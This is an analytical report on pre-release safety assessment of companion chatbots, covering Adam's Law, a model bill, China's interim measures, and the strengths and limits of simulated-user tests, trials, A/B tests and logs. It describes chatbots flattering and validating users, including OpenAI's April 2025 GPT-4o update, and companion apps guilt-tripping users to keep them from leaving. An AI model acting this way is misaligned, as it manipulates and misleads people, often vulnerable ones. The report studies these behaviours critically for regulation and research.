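Australia's online safety code requires companies to assess the risk that a system will produce restricted material, such as sexually explicit content or instructions for violence, according to *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026), which compares chatbot rules in several places. This test covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps, but it could miss a persona that makes a lonely user dependent on it without ever producing restricted material.

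These methods work best together. A broad product definition is the safest trigger for an assessment because the operator doesn't have to know in advance which feature is dangerous. A list of features is suited to those that legislators already want to restrict, and a list of effects helps the operator know what to look for. Adam's Law combines all three to some degree, because the four harms it covers guide the assessment.

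### Whether the terms are too vague to follow

*Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, objects to undefined terms in two Washington State bills, such as "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment." Without definitions, courts would have to argue about tone and intent, and cautious companies might restrict harmless conversations. The foundation asks for objective, testable requirements on concrete product features. Ambrose similarly notes that one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite while another may find them sycophantic.

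In California, a business coalition raised several objections to a draft of Adam's Law in the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from April:

- Nobody can say what would severely harm a "reasonable child" when the term covers every age up to 17.
- A ban on attempts to "diagnose or treat" a child might cover ordinary wellness suggestions.
- The draft required reminders "periodically" without giving an interval.

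The objection is weak against default settings, because memory, notifications and session length are the kind of concrete features that the Reason Foundation wants rules to address.

Legislators also fixed some of the wording. The enacted law ties privacy and discrimination harms to existing state and federal law, as the business coalition suggested. Ambrose quotes a draft that would have barred "excessively sycophantic" responses, while the final text refers to excessive praise or flattery "that is disproportionate to the context", which is narrower but still requires judgement. The law still refers to a "reasonable child" and does not define "periodically".

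A single gushing reply does not automatically break the law, which requires reasonable measures against such replies. Companies can measure flattery once they choose a definition. Ambrose cites research in which Anthropic classed 9% of its chatbot's answers as sycophantic. An operator could write down its own definition, measure the rate before and after an update, and let others criticise the definition and the results.

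A vague term does less harm in a testing requirement than in a rule that carries penalties, because an operator that must test for flattery can start with an imperfect definition and improve it. Adam's Law attaches penalties to its flattery rule, so the complaint about vagueness is still fair there.

### General assistants and large companies' products

Some of the biggest disputes are over whether these laws should cover general-purpose chatbots. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies had heavy input into many state chatbot bills. Some became law in 2026 with exemptions for most of the most popular chatbots.

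Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could benefit companies such as Meta and Google. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen any model bill but described Google as "consistent on what they want to see".

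The six bills mainly concern disclosures, crisis protocols and protections for minors, and none imposes a general duty to produce evidence before release. Their exemptions still matter for such a duty because legislators often reuse definitions. Adam's Law, for example, reuses California's earlier definition of a companion chatbot.

Ambrose defends a distinction between companions and general assistants. The original CHAT Act, a Senate bill about AI companions, would have covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Amazon's Echo and Apple's Siri, though their makers did not design them as companions. Ambrose argues that such a broad law imposes burdens where the risk of emotional dependence is negligible, for example on a shop's customer service chatbot. Ambrose prefers the revised CHAT Act 2.0, which sorts chatbots into tiers.

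The argument is convincing for shops but weaker for general assistants. Adam Raine used ChatGPT, a general assistant. NPR reports that the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide after developing a relationship with Gemini, is suing Google over his death. Google responded that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. These lawsuits show that people form close attachments to general assistants, though they don't establish what caused either death. Fraser and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT has more than a million suicide-related conversations a week.

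Small differences in wording can determine whether a law covers general assistants such as ChatGPT. California excludes chatbots that companies use "only for" purposes such as customer service or productivity. New York excludes tools "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help. Fraser and colleagues conclude that California's earlier companion chatbot law appears to cover ChatGPT, but that it is unclear whether New York's law does. They want legislators to include general assistants explicitly.

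An exemption based on whether a chatbot is a separate app or part of a larger product is harder to defend than one based on what the chatbot does. A persona that flirts with a teenager poses much the same risk inside a social network as in its own app. A tiered law could set lighter requirements for an assistant with no persona or lasting memory, and apply the full duty once the company adds either.

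### When a change requires a new check

Under Adam's Law, an operator must assess a chatbot again before releasing a substantial modification, which means a new version, new release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". The law does not define "materially", and the operator is the first to judge whether an update qualifies. The operator often can't tell whether an update changes performance materially without running some of the tests it might hope to avoid.

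The Future of Life Institute's model bill requires a new independent evaluation upon "any substantive change" to the chatbot or its underlying model. It specifically includes changes to:

- model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its replies;
- content policies;
- safety filters and other guardrails;
- data practices;
- deployment contexts, such as offering an adult product in schools.

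Even an unchanged chatbot would need an evaluation at least every 12 months. This rule deals with gradual drift, in which several small updates, none substantial alone, add up to a big change. Adam's Law sets no regular schedule for the operator's own assessment. An earlier draft required one every year, but legislators dropped that requirement.

The model bill's broad trigger has drawbacks. An operator that adjusts its model's weights every month would need twelve evaluations a year, in a state that might have only five evaluators. The business coalition behind the California Chamber of Commerce letter says companies under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of large platforms, already face a continuous loop of audits.

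The bill also requires a new evaluation when a company repairs a faulty safety filter, but doesn't make clear whether the company must wait for that evaluation before releasing the repair. If it must, children keep the faulty filter in the meantime; otherwise, companies can release changes before they are evaluated. A better rule would let companies release urgent safety fixes immediately, with an evaluation soon afterwards.

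Adam's Law requires an outside audit less often than an operator's own assessment. The table shows the timing for operators that admit children and meet the $500 million revenue threshold for audits.

| Situation | Operator's assessment before release? | Outside audit before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chatbot, no substantial modification | No | No, but a first audit is due by 1 January 2029 |
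| New chatbot, released before 2029 | Yes | No, but a first audit is due by 1 January 2029 |
| New chatbot, released after 1 January 2029 | Yes | Yes |
| Substantial modification before the first audit | Yes | No |
| Substantial modification after the first audit, with no increase in child safety risk | Yes | No, but audits recur every two years |
| Substantial modification after the first audit, with an increase in child safety risk | Yes | Yes |

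The last two rows show the law's main weakness on timing. An auditor must examine a modified chatbot before release only if the operator's own assessment "shows an increased child safety risk". An operator that tests lightly may therefore miss an increase that thorough testing would find, and release the update at once instead of paying for an audit and waiting for it.

The law does not explicitly require the assessment to compare the new version with the old one either. Suppose an operator tests a new persona in 100 simulated conversations and finds five harmful replies. If the old persona produced two in the same test, the risk has gone up, but an operator that never tested the old persona has no increase to report. If the operator instead tests both and adds a filter that reduces the new persona's harmful replies to two, the law doesn't specify whether the risk before or after filtering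 counts.

Legislators could reduce this problem by tying the audit to the kind of change. For example, they could require an audit for any new form of memory or any new romantic persona, whatever the operator's own tests showed.

### Four hard cases

The cases below assume an operator that admits children, has revenue above the threshold and has already had its first audit.

If a chatbot that used to remember only a user's name and language begins to summarise every conversation and use the summaries later, this materially changes what the product can do, so Adam's Law requires a new assessment. The assessment should test the chatbot with memory on, even if memory is off by default for children, because parents can turn it on. An auditor would examine the feature before release only if the assessment showed an increased risk.

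Under the model bill, the upgrade requires an independent evaluation because it changes data practices, even if the model's weights stay the same. The evaluator must include longer conversations with simulated minors. The bill does not require these conversations to extend over several weeks, although a problem with memory might appear over that period.

A smaller upgrade is harder to classify. If the chatbot already draws on the last 20 conversations and the operator raises the limit to 200, the operator could say that nothing material has changed because the function is the same. That argument would be weak if the larger memory let the chatbot refer back to months of conversations about self-harm.

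Suppose engineers train a chatbot's model a little further so that its replies sound more affectionate. The operator could claim that neither functionality nor performance has materially changed, because the app gains no new function and the model scores the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning. A prosecutor could answer that Adam's Law treats flattery, romantic interest and emotional reliance as risks to children, so a shift in how often they occur is a change in performance. The prosecutor has the better argument, but the wording of the law leaves the question open.

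The model bill applies more clearly to further training, because that changes the weights. But engineers can often make a chatbot warmer by rewriting its standing instructions, without changing the weights. The evaluator's involvement would then depend on whether the new instructions counted as a content policy or as some other substantive change. The bill also forbids companies from optimising a chatbot for minors' agreement, engagement or session length.

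Fraser and colleagues describe a backlash and reports of emotional loss after OpenAI reduced the emotional and personal qualities of its GPT-4o model. This is a reason to test any large change in tone, whether it makes a chatbot warmer or colder.

Suppose an operator A/B tests a new feature on a random 1% of users to see whether they return more often. For a chatbot with 800 million users, roughly ChatGPT's size according to Fraser and colleagues, that is 8 million people. Adam's Law sets no minimum number of users, so if the feature is a substantial modification and the test group includes Californians, the operator needs an assessment first. The operator could avoid this requirement by running the test only in other states.

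The audit rule applies before a modification becomes "publicly available", while the assessment rule applies before the modification is available to users in the state. An operator could argue that a limited test is not yet public and needs no audit, even if the assessment shows an increased risk. If courts accepted that argument, millions of people could use a feature before any auditor reviewed it.

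The model bill bars a company from deploying an uncertified chatbot "for public use" but doesn't define deployment. A test on unsuspecting members of the public seems to count as public use, but a trial with a few dozen paid adult volunteers probably does not.

**A new model behind an unchanged app.** The operator replaces the underlying language model but keeps the app's name, characters and buttons. Adam's Law applies if the replacement materially changes how the chatbot performs. Two models can give very different replies to the same distressed teenager, so an operator that claims they are equivalent should have to show test results. The model bill explicitly covers the underlying model, so replacing it requires a new evaluation.

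Many companion apps rent their models from another company, which may update them on its own schedule. The company that offers the chatbot has the duty under Adam's Law, so it needs advance notice from its supplier, or at least the ability to stay on the old model while it tests the new one. The model bill partly addresses this by requiring developers to give operators documentation and tools. But each operator would need its own evaluation, so one update to a popular model could require hundreds of evaluations at once.

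### Products already on the market and staged release

Under Adam's Law, an operator can keep an existing chatbot on the market without a risk assessment as long as it does not substantially modify the chatbot. A draft would have required operators to comply with the assessment duty by 1 July 2027, whether or not their chatbots were new. The California Chamber of Commerce asked in a letter for more time for existing products. The final text went further and removed the duty for those that are not substantially modified.

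This gap will narrow as operators update their products. It also gives them a reason to release risky features shortly before 1 July 2027, when the assessment duty begins. The default settings and other protections for children apply to both old and new chatbots from that date, so a memory feature released in June 2027 would still have to be off by default for children. However, until the next substantial modification, no one would have to assess what the feature does when a parent turns it on. The model bill's three-month deadline for existing products closes the gap but could overwhelm a small group of evaluators.

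Staged release means offering a feature to a small group and expanding only if the results are acceptable. It helps answer one practical objection in the California Chamber of Commerce letter. The draft required data from actual use, and the coalition asked how an operator could supply it for a chatbot nobody had used yet. Legislators removed the requirement, but they could have split it into two steps, requiring simulated conversations before the first trial and data from that trial before wider release.

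Adam's Law permits staged release but does not include a second check before wider release. Once the operator has assessed a feature and started a trial, expanding from 1% of users to everyone does not change the chatbot, so it does not clearly require another assessment. Even if the trial showed that teenagers were sleeping less, the operator would not have to redo the assessment before expanding, though the law's other protections would still apply.

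A sensible procedure would start with a small group of consenting adults, set stopping rules in advance, and require an updated assessment before the feature reaches children or a large share of users. It would also plan for how to withdraw the feature. Fraser and colleagues criticise companion companies for making major changes abruptly and recommend notice and gradual restrictions, because some users will have come to depend on the product. Starting with a small group limits how many people are affected if the feature is withdrawn.

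### China's security assessment

A national rule in China requires companies to submit an assessment before launch. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft in December 2025. The regulator and four other agencies issued the final Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

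The final scope is narrower than the draft's. The draft covered products that imitate human personality and engage in "emotional interaction" with people, according to the law-firm commentary *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026). The final text requires that interaction to be continuous, according to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education and scientific research fall outside the rules if they involve no continuous emotional interaction.

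Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists what triggers a security assessment:

- launching a human-like interaction service, or adding such features to an existing service;
- using new technology that significantly changes the service;
- reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- security risks that may affect national security or the public interest;
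- other circumstances that the regulator specifies.

The rule on added features handles general assistants better than many US exemptions do. A company can offer a work assistant without this assessment, but must carry one out if it adds a persona that provides ongoing companionship. It remains unclear whether tuning an assistant to be warmer triggers the assessment, because someone has to decide whether that involves new technology and a significant change.

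The user thresholds add a second check as a product grows. The assessment must cover user numbers, time spent on the service and users' ages, as well as protections for minors and responses to people in crisis. A company has little real usage data before launch, but it can report such data by the time it reaches 100,000 monthly users. California could copy this check without delaying small trials.

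董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find that the central concept is still poorly defined. They propose a general definition with a list of examples, and an advance risk evaluation.

Providers send their reports to the provincial office of the internet regulator, which reviews them in writing each year. If a provider skips an assessment, the regulator can order one and inspect the company's premises. App stores must check a service's assessment status before listing it. Latham & Watkins describes a duty to submit the report before launch, but no duty to wait for the regulator's approval.

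The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. The authorities' power to suspend a service is a more serious threat. The same rules prohibit content that violates "socialist core values", so the officials who check child safety also enforce political censorship. The reports go to the government, and Latham & Watkins mentions no duty to publish them or show them to independent researchers.

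## What studies can show about a feature's safety

An operator that has to assess a feature before release can choose from several kinds of study, and each leaves different questions open.

| Kind of study | What it can show before release | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | How the chatbot replies in chosen situations | What those replies do to a person |
| Randomised trial with volunteers | Changes in mood, beliefs or habits over days or weeks | Rare harms, slow harms, and effects on people the trial excludes |
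| A/B test | Small average effects in a very large group | Anything the company doesn't measure; the test is also a roll-out |
| Conversation logs | How people used an earlier version | What would have happened without the feature |
| Incident reports | Which severe harms to look for, from earlier versions | How common they are, and often what caused them |

To measure a feature's effect, researchers have to compare two versions of a product that differ only in that feature. Suppose an operator tests a companion chatbot with memory and finds harmful replies in 15% of conversations. That figure describes the whole product. If the operator repeats the conversations with memory off and the rate is 14%, memory adds little harm, but the product is still dangerous.

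### Tests with simulated users

Simulated users are well suited to tests on dangerous topics because they put no real person at risk. In 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and the research group FAR.AI used them to test publicly available chatbots. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, called MIRROR-Eval. An AI model played six people, including a teenage boy, a teenage girl and an elderly widow, who were thinking about suicide in half the conversations and planning it in the other half. There were 960 conversations of 20 turns each, and a second AI model checked every chatbot reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of professional care.

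The products differed widely. At least five harmful marks appeared in 77% of conversations with Replika and in 85% to 93% of those with three Character.AI characters, compared with 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. A general assistant was not necessarily safe, since Grok 4.3 reached 83%.

These results are a good reason to investigate the worst products, but they don't show which feature a regulator should restrict. The researchers say their data cannot separate the effects of training, standing instructions and product design. They did vary one feature, the persona, by testing three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a bully and a therapist) that ran on the same default model. The rates were 85%, 87% and 93%, so the choice among these personas made much less difference than the choice of product.

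Results also depend heavily on the situations testers choose. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, simulated nine users with conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder. Each simulated user first had 40 getting-to-know-you exchanges with Replika to give the app some history to draw on. Of 1,674 Replika replies, 15.2% were harmful. When the researchers repeated the test on Character.AI, 35.7% of the replies were harmful.

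The most useful finding is how much the rate of harmful replies varied by topic, which the average does not show. Replika gave no harmful replies to a depressed user who expressed active suicidal thoughts. But when that user talked about withdrawing from other people, 47% of replies were harmful, and when a user with an eating disorder talked about making up for having eaten, 62.5% were. An operator that tested only explicit talk of suicide would have found no harmful replies.

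The two tests' results on Replika and suicide also seem to conflict. The difference may come from different definitions of harm, from changes to the app, or from chance, because Juneja and Lomidze's result on active suicidal thoughts is based on only a few dozen replies. A regulator that accepts simulated tests would need to set the scenarios and definitions in advance, or operators could choose the ones that make their chatbots look safer.

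A safety test's results also depend on the length of the conversations it covers. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models as companions in 1,300 settings, each with its own simulated user, character and scenario. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations were unsafe, compared with 19.7% at three turns, 25.1% at five and 28.1% at seven. Of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, 84% had started with a safe reply, so a test of single replies would miss most of these failures.

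An operator could also get a better score by choosing a gentler simulated user. When the CompanionSafe researchers changed only the AI model that played the user, on a smaller set of scenarios, the overall unsafe rate ranged from 5.1% to 18.7%. They used the most demanding model for their main results, which is right for finding faults. But the simulated user was instructed to push for a particular failure, so the 28% figure is not an estimate of how many real conversations go wrong.

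Such a test is fairest when it runs identical scenarios on the old and new versions of a product. Even then, seven or 20 turns in one sitting can't show how a chatbot's memory feature affects users over three months. Testers can simulate months of visits, but they would have to assume how a person changes over that time, which is part of what they want to find out.

### How far automated judges agree with people

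Large tests produce too many transcripts for people to read, so researchers usually have an AI model label them and then check a sample by hand. CompanionSafe checked 390 conversations. Claude Sonnet 5, the model it chose for labeling, labeled 18.7% of them unsafe, and human raters labeled 17.3% unsafe. Agreement on individual conversations was 0.95 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

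The same judge agreed less with human raters when the chatbot was fairly safe, which is the case that matters most for a product close to release. Its kappa fell to 0.79 on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another candidate judge, GPT-4o, had a kappa of only 0.11 on that chatbot, although it marked 5.5% of conversations as unsafe and people marked 4.7%. Comparing only these totals would have made GPT-4o look accurate, but it and the human raters had each flagged six or seven conversations, most of them different.

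A high agreement rate can also mislead. Juneja and Lomidze report that their automated safety labels matched human labels on 86.8% of 250 exchanges. If about 15% of those exchanges were harmful, as in the full set, an automated judge that labeled everything harmless would have matched about 85%. An operator should therefore report how many harmful replies its judge caught and how many harmless ones it flagged.

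MIRROR-Eval had six experts review its definitions of the behaviours, which they mostly approved, but they did not check the AI judge's labels on the transcripts. Only two-thirds accepted the definition of "substituting professional care". In companion apps, that behaviour also rose the most, from 2.0 to 5.8 marks per conversation, when the simulated person moved from thinking about suicide to planning it. The team revised its definitions after the review. The gap between the best and worst products is probably too wide for labelling errors to explain, but the counts for single behaviours are less certain.

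### Randomised trials with volunteers

Only studies with people can show how a chatbot's replies affect them. In a randomised trial, researchers assign each person a version by chance, so the groups should otherwise be alike.

Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They assigned each participant to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive, engaging voice. They also assigned each participant to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

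At the same amount of daily use, people with the engaging or the neutral voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, although a legislator might expect the engaging voice to make people more dependent. The advantage faded among heavy users, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less with other people than heavy users of text did.

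Comparing the groups "at the same amount of daily use" leaves out any harm the engaging voice does by keeping people talking. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text for 4.4. A regulator would also want to see the groups compared without adjusting for time.

Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how long each person talked, so people who were having a bad month may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone lonelier than they would otherwise have been. Average use was about five minutes a day, and 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, so the results provide little evidence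 about a teenager who talks to one for three hours a night.

### The experiments on sycophancy

Experiments have isolated sycophancy better than any other chatbot design feature. The California Assembly committee that analysed Adam's Law in July 2026 relied on two of these experiments.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) showed that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It also reported three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight turns, those who used the sycophantic one felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who used the other, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

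The design also separated sycophancy from two features that people often confuse with it. In another experiment, some replies had a warm, human-like tone and others a machine-like one, and the tone made no significant difference to people's judgements or intentions. It also didn't matter whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written the reply, which gives experimental support to the doubts about disclosure notices that Oduro's interviews raised. The main limitation is that the researchers measured people's intentions just after the conversation, not whether they later apologised.

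The committee also cited *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), in which 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but someone might guess "numbers that go up by two". A chatbot that offers 8-10-12 seems to confirm that guess, although the example fits both rules.

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that this would mislead even a perfectly rational person who took the examples for a fair sample. Call the person's starting evidence *d*₀, a possible rule *h*, and the chatbot's new example *d*₁. If the chatbot picks *d*₁ to fit the person's current guess, then averaged over many people

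E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

On average, people end up no closer to the truth than before, but each person becomes more confident in the guess they happened to start with.

In the experiment, 29.5% of people who saw random even numbers found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those who used a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses and 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 without such instructions. A number puzzle is very different from a teenager's worries, but the result matters for the design of safety tests. If an operator had compared only a "sycophantic" version with its normal product, it would have found no significant difference and might have concluded that sycophancy was harmless, when the normal product also made people less likely to find the rule.

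The opposite mistake is to test an unrealistically strong version of a feature. The "more sycophantic" chatbots in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) flattered and agreed with users more than any other model measured. Such an experiment can show that sycophancy affects people's decisions, but it may exaggerate the effect of current products. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in their live experiment by matching their chatbot's rate of endorsement to that of leading commercial models.

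A later, longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social contacts than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with others.

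This supports the concern that flattery affects relationships, but the effect was small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. Cheng and Lee worked on both projects, so it isn't a fully independent confirmation. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The chatbots also kept no memory between conversations, so this trial can't show whether memory would have made the effect larger. An operator could find out by adding memory for half of each group.

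### Short-term relief and long-term harm

Most experiments on companion chatbots measure only short-term comfort, but a chatbot that comforts someone now can still leave them worse off a year later. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarises earlier research, reports that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a companion chatbot helped less than daily texting with another person. An operator could therefore make the same product look helpful or disappointing by choosing what to compare it with.

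The timing of measurement can matter as much. For *Beyond Her* (2026), Deng, Xie and colleagues built a companion platform and had 102 adults use it for a week, then stop for a week. People who began with depression, loneliness or anxiety felt relief while they used it, but some of these groups had worse symptoms of depression after they stopped. A trial that ended on day seven would have recorded only the relief. The study is small and everyone in it used the companions, so other causes are possible, but it is still a good reason to measure people again after a trial ends.

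*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these studies, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intense use had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. The researchers take this as support for the idea that chatbots displace human company.

The data fit that idea, but they also fit the reverse, that people who lose touch with friends turn to a chatbot. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being all at once, so it can't show which changed first. The associations were small, nearly two-thirds of the original participants had dropped out, and the survey compared users rather than features.

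No operator will wait a year before every release, but an operator can plan a long-term comparison before launch and begin it on the first day. For example, it can give the feature to randomly chosen consenting adults some months before others. Once everyone has the feature, there is no longer a group without it to compare against.

### A/B tests and what they reward

An A/B test can include millions of real users, so it can detect effects far too small for a university study to find. It provides evidence about safety only if the company measures outcomes related to safety.

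*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how six popular companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. In roughly four out of ten cases, the app tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. One app, Flourish, never did this, so the behaviour is avoidable.

The researchers then reproduced the tactics in experiments with about 3,300 US adults. Manipulative goodbyes increased people's activity in the chat after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger drove the increase, not enjoyment. Participants also saw the tactics as manipulative and were more inclined to leave the app. A company that A/B tested the tactics and counted only messages would have judged them a success.

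User ratings are also weak evidence of safety, because they measure whether people like a feature. Sycophancy is dangerous partly because people like it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made this mistake with ChatGPT in April 2025. Its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

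Before release, the company had three main kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- **Offline tests**, which run a model on prepared questions without real users, generally looked good. None of the tests that decided whether to release the model tracked sycophancy.
- **A/B tests** suggested that the small number of users who tried the new version liked it.
- **Expert testers** talked with the model by hand. Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy.

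OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had scored well. It released the update, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The roll-out ran from 24 to 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

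An outsider who received only a summary of the scores would probably have approved the update too. With the full evidence, a careful outsider could have noticed that OpenAI had added a reward for pleasing users and had no release test for sycophancy. The outsider could then have asked OpenAI to run one of the sycophancy tests that researchers had already published on the old and new versions, which might have taken only hours.

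The evidence would have justified concluding only that nobody had shown the update to be safe with respect to sycophancy, which is enough to rule out the claim under a reasonable-basis standard. It would not have shown that the update was dangerous. The outsider could not have identified which change was responsible, because OpenAI had bundled them. OpenAI says memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

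The account gives no test scores or sample sizes, so readers have to trust the company's description of its own evidence. OpenAI did draw a useful lesson from the case, promising to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement.

### Conversation logs and incident reports

The GPT-4o fault was so common that users noticed it within days. For less common problems, a company has to search its logs. According to the committee analysis, OpenAI's own data suggest that about 560,000 users a week may show signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. That is about one in 1,400 of its 800 million users, which is too rare for any university study to find enough such people by chance.

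The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, because some users would have developed psychosis anyway. To learn whether a feature contributes to symptoms, the company would have to compare similar users with and without it. Chat logs end when the user closes the app, so they seldom show whether someone slept or went to hospital.

Before a release, logs exist only for earlier versions, but testers can use the real conversations in them to script simulated users. If teenagers in the logs return to the same distressing subject at 2 a.m., testers can reproduce that pattern with a new memory feature.

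People outside the company have to rely on what users choose to publish. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed relevant to teenagers. Users described comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, but also dependence, characters that drifted into unwanted romance, and grief when an update changed a companion. Such posts are a good source of hypotheses about features, but they can't show how common these experiences are, because people with strong experiences are more likely to post. The researchers also inferred from the text that the writers were teenagers, without verifying anyone's age.

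Incident reports have the same limitation but can contain much more detail. The committee lists cases in which families or authorities allege that a chatbot contributed to a suicide or an attack, and sometimes includes the final messages. One well-documented case can prove that a safeguard failed, and testers can learn from it exactly what to try next. An increase in reports after an update may mean that the product became more dangerous, that more people used it, or that news coverage led more people to come forward.

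### Why a clean trial can't rule out rare harm

Suppose an operator gives a feature to *n* people and none of them suffers a certain severe harm. The true risk may still be above zero, because the trial may have been lucky. If each person's risk is *p*, the chance that nobody is harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

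(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a product with 100 million users.

| Participants, none harmed | Highest plausible risk | People harmed among 100 million users at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

The trial by Fang and colleagues, large for its field, had 981 participants. Even a trial 30 times as big in which no one came to serious harm couldn't rule out serious harm to 10,000 people, though the true number might be zero. Such a result would also apply only to the period of the trial and to people like the participants. Four weeks without serious harm among healthy adults would be very weak evidence about a year of use by depressed teenagers.

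Real trials are harder still, because suicide attempts and psychosis also happen to people who don't use chatbots. A large trial would almost always record some of these events, so researchers would have to compare a group that has the feature with one that doesn't. Suppose one person in 1,000 would have a psychiatric emergency during the trial without the feature, and the feature doubles that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the trial would need about 23,500 people in each group. If the feature raised the risk by a tenth, the trial would need about 1.6 million in each.

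Only a large operator could run the bigger trial, and only as an A/B test on its users. A trial of that size would itself be a release. If the feature raised the risk by a tenth, about 160 more people in the group that received it would have an emergency, which is the harm the evidence was supposed to prevent.

Before release, an operator can therefore show that its chatbot's rate of dangerous replies, in agreed situations, is below an agreed limit. The rule of three applies here as well, but simulated conversations can be run in large numbers, and CompanionSafe completed more than 51,000 of them. An operator can also show in a trial of several weeks that a feature causes no large, common harm to adults. It can't show that a feature never contributes to a suicide. For rare harms, as for slow ones, the remaining evidence has to come from monitoring after release.

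### Trials with children and people in distress

Researchers most often leave out the people who most need protection. Deng and colleagues accepted only adults and excluded anyone with a serious mental health condition or in psychiatric treatment. In the preprint of their paper on sycophancy, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit participants' distress. Both decisions were responsible, but they mean that the results may not apply to a suicidal 15-year-old.

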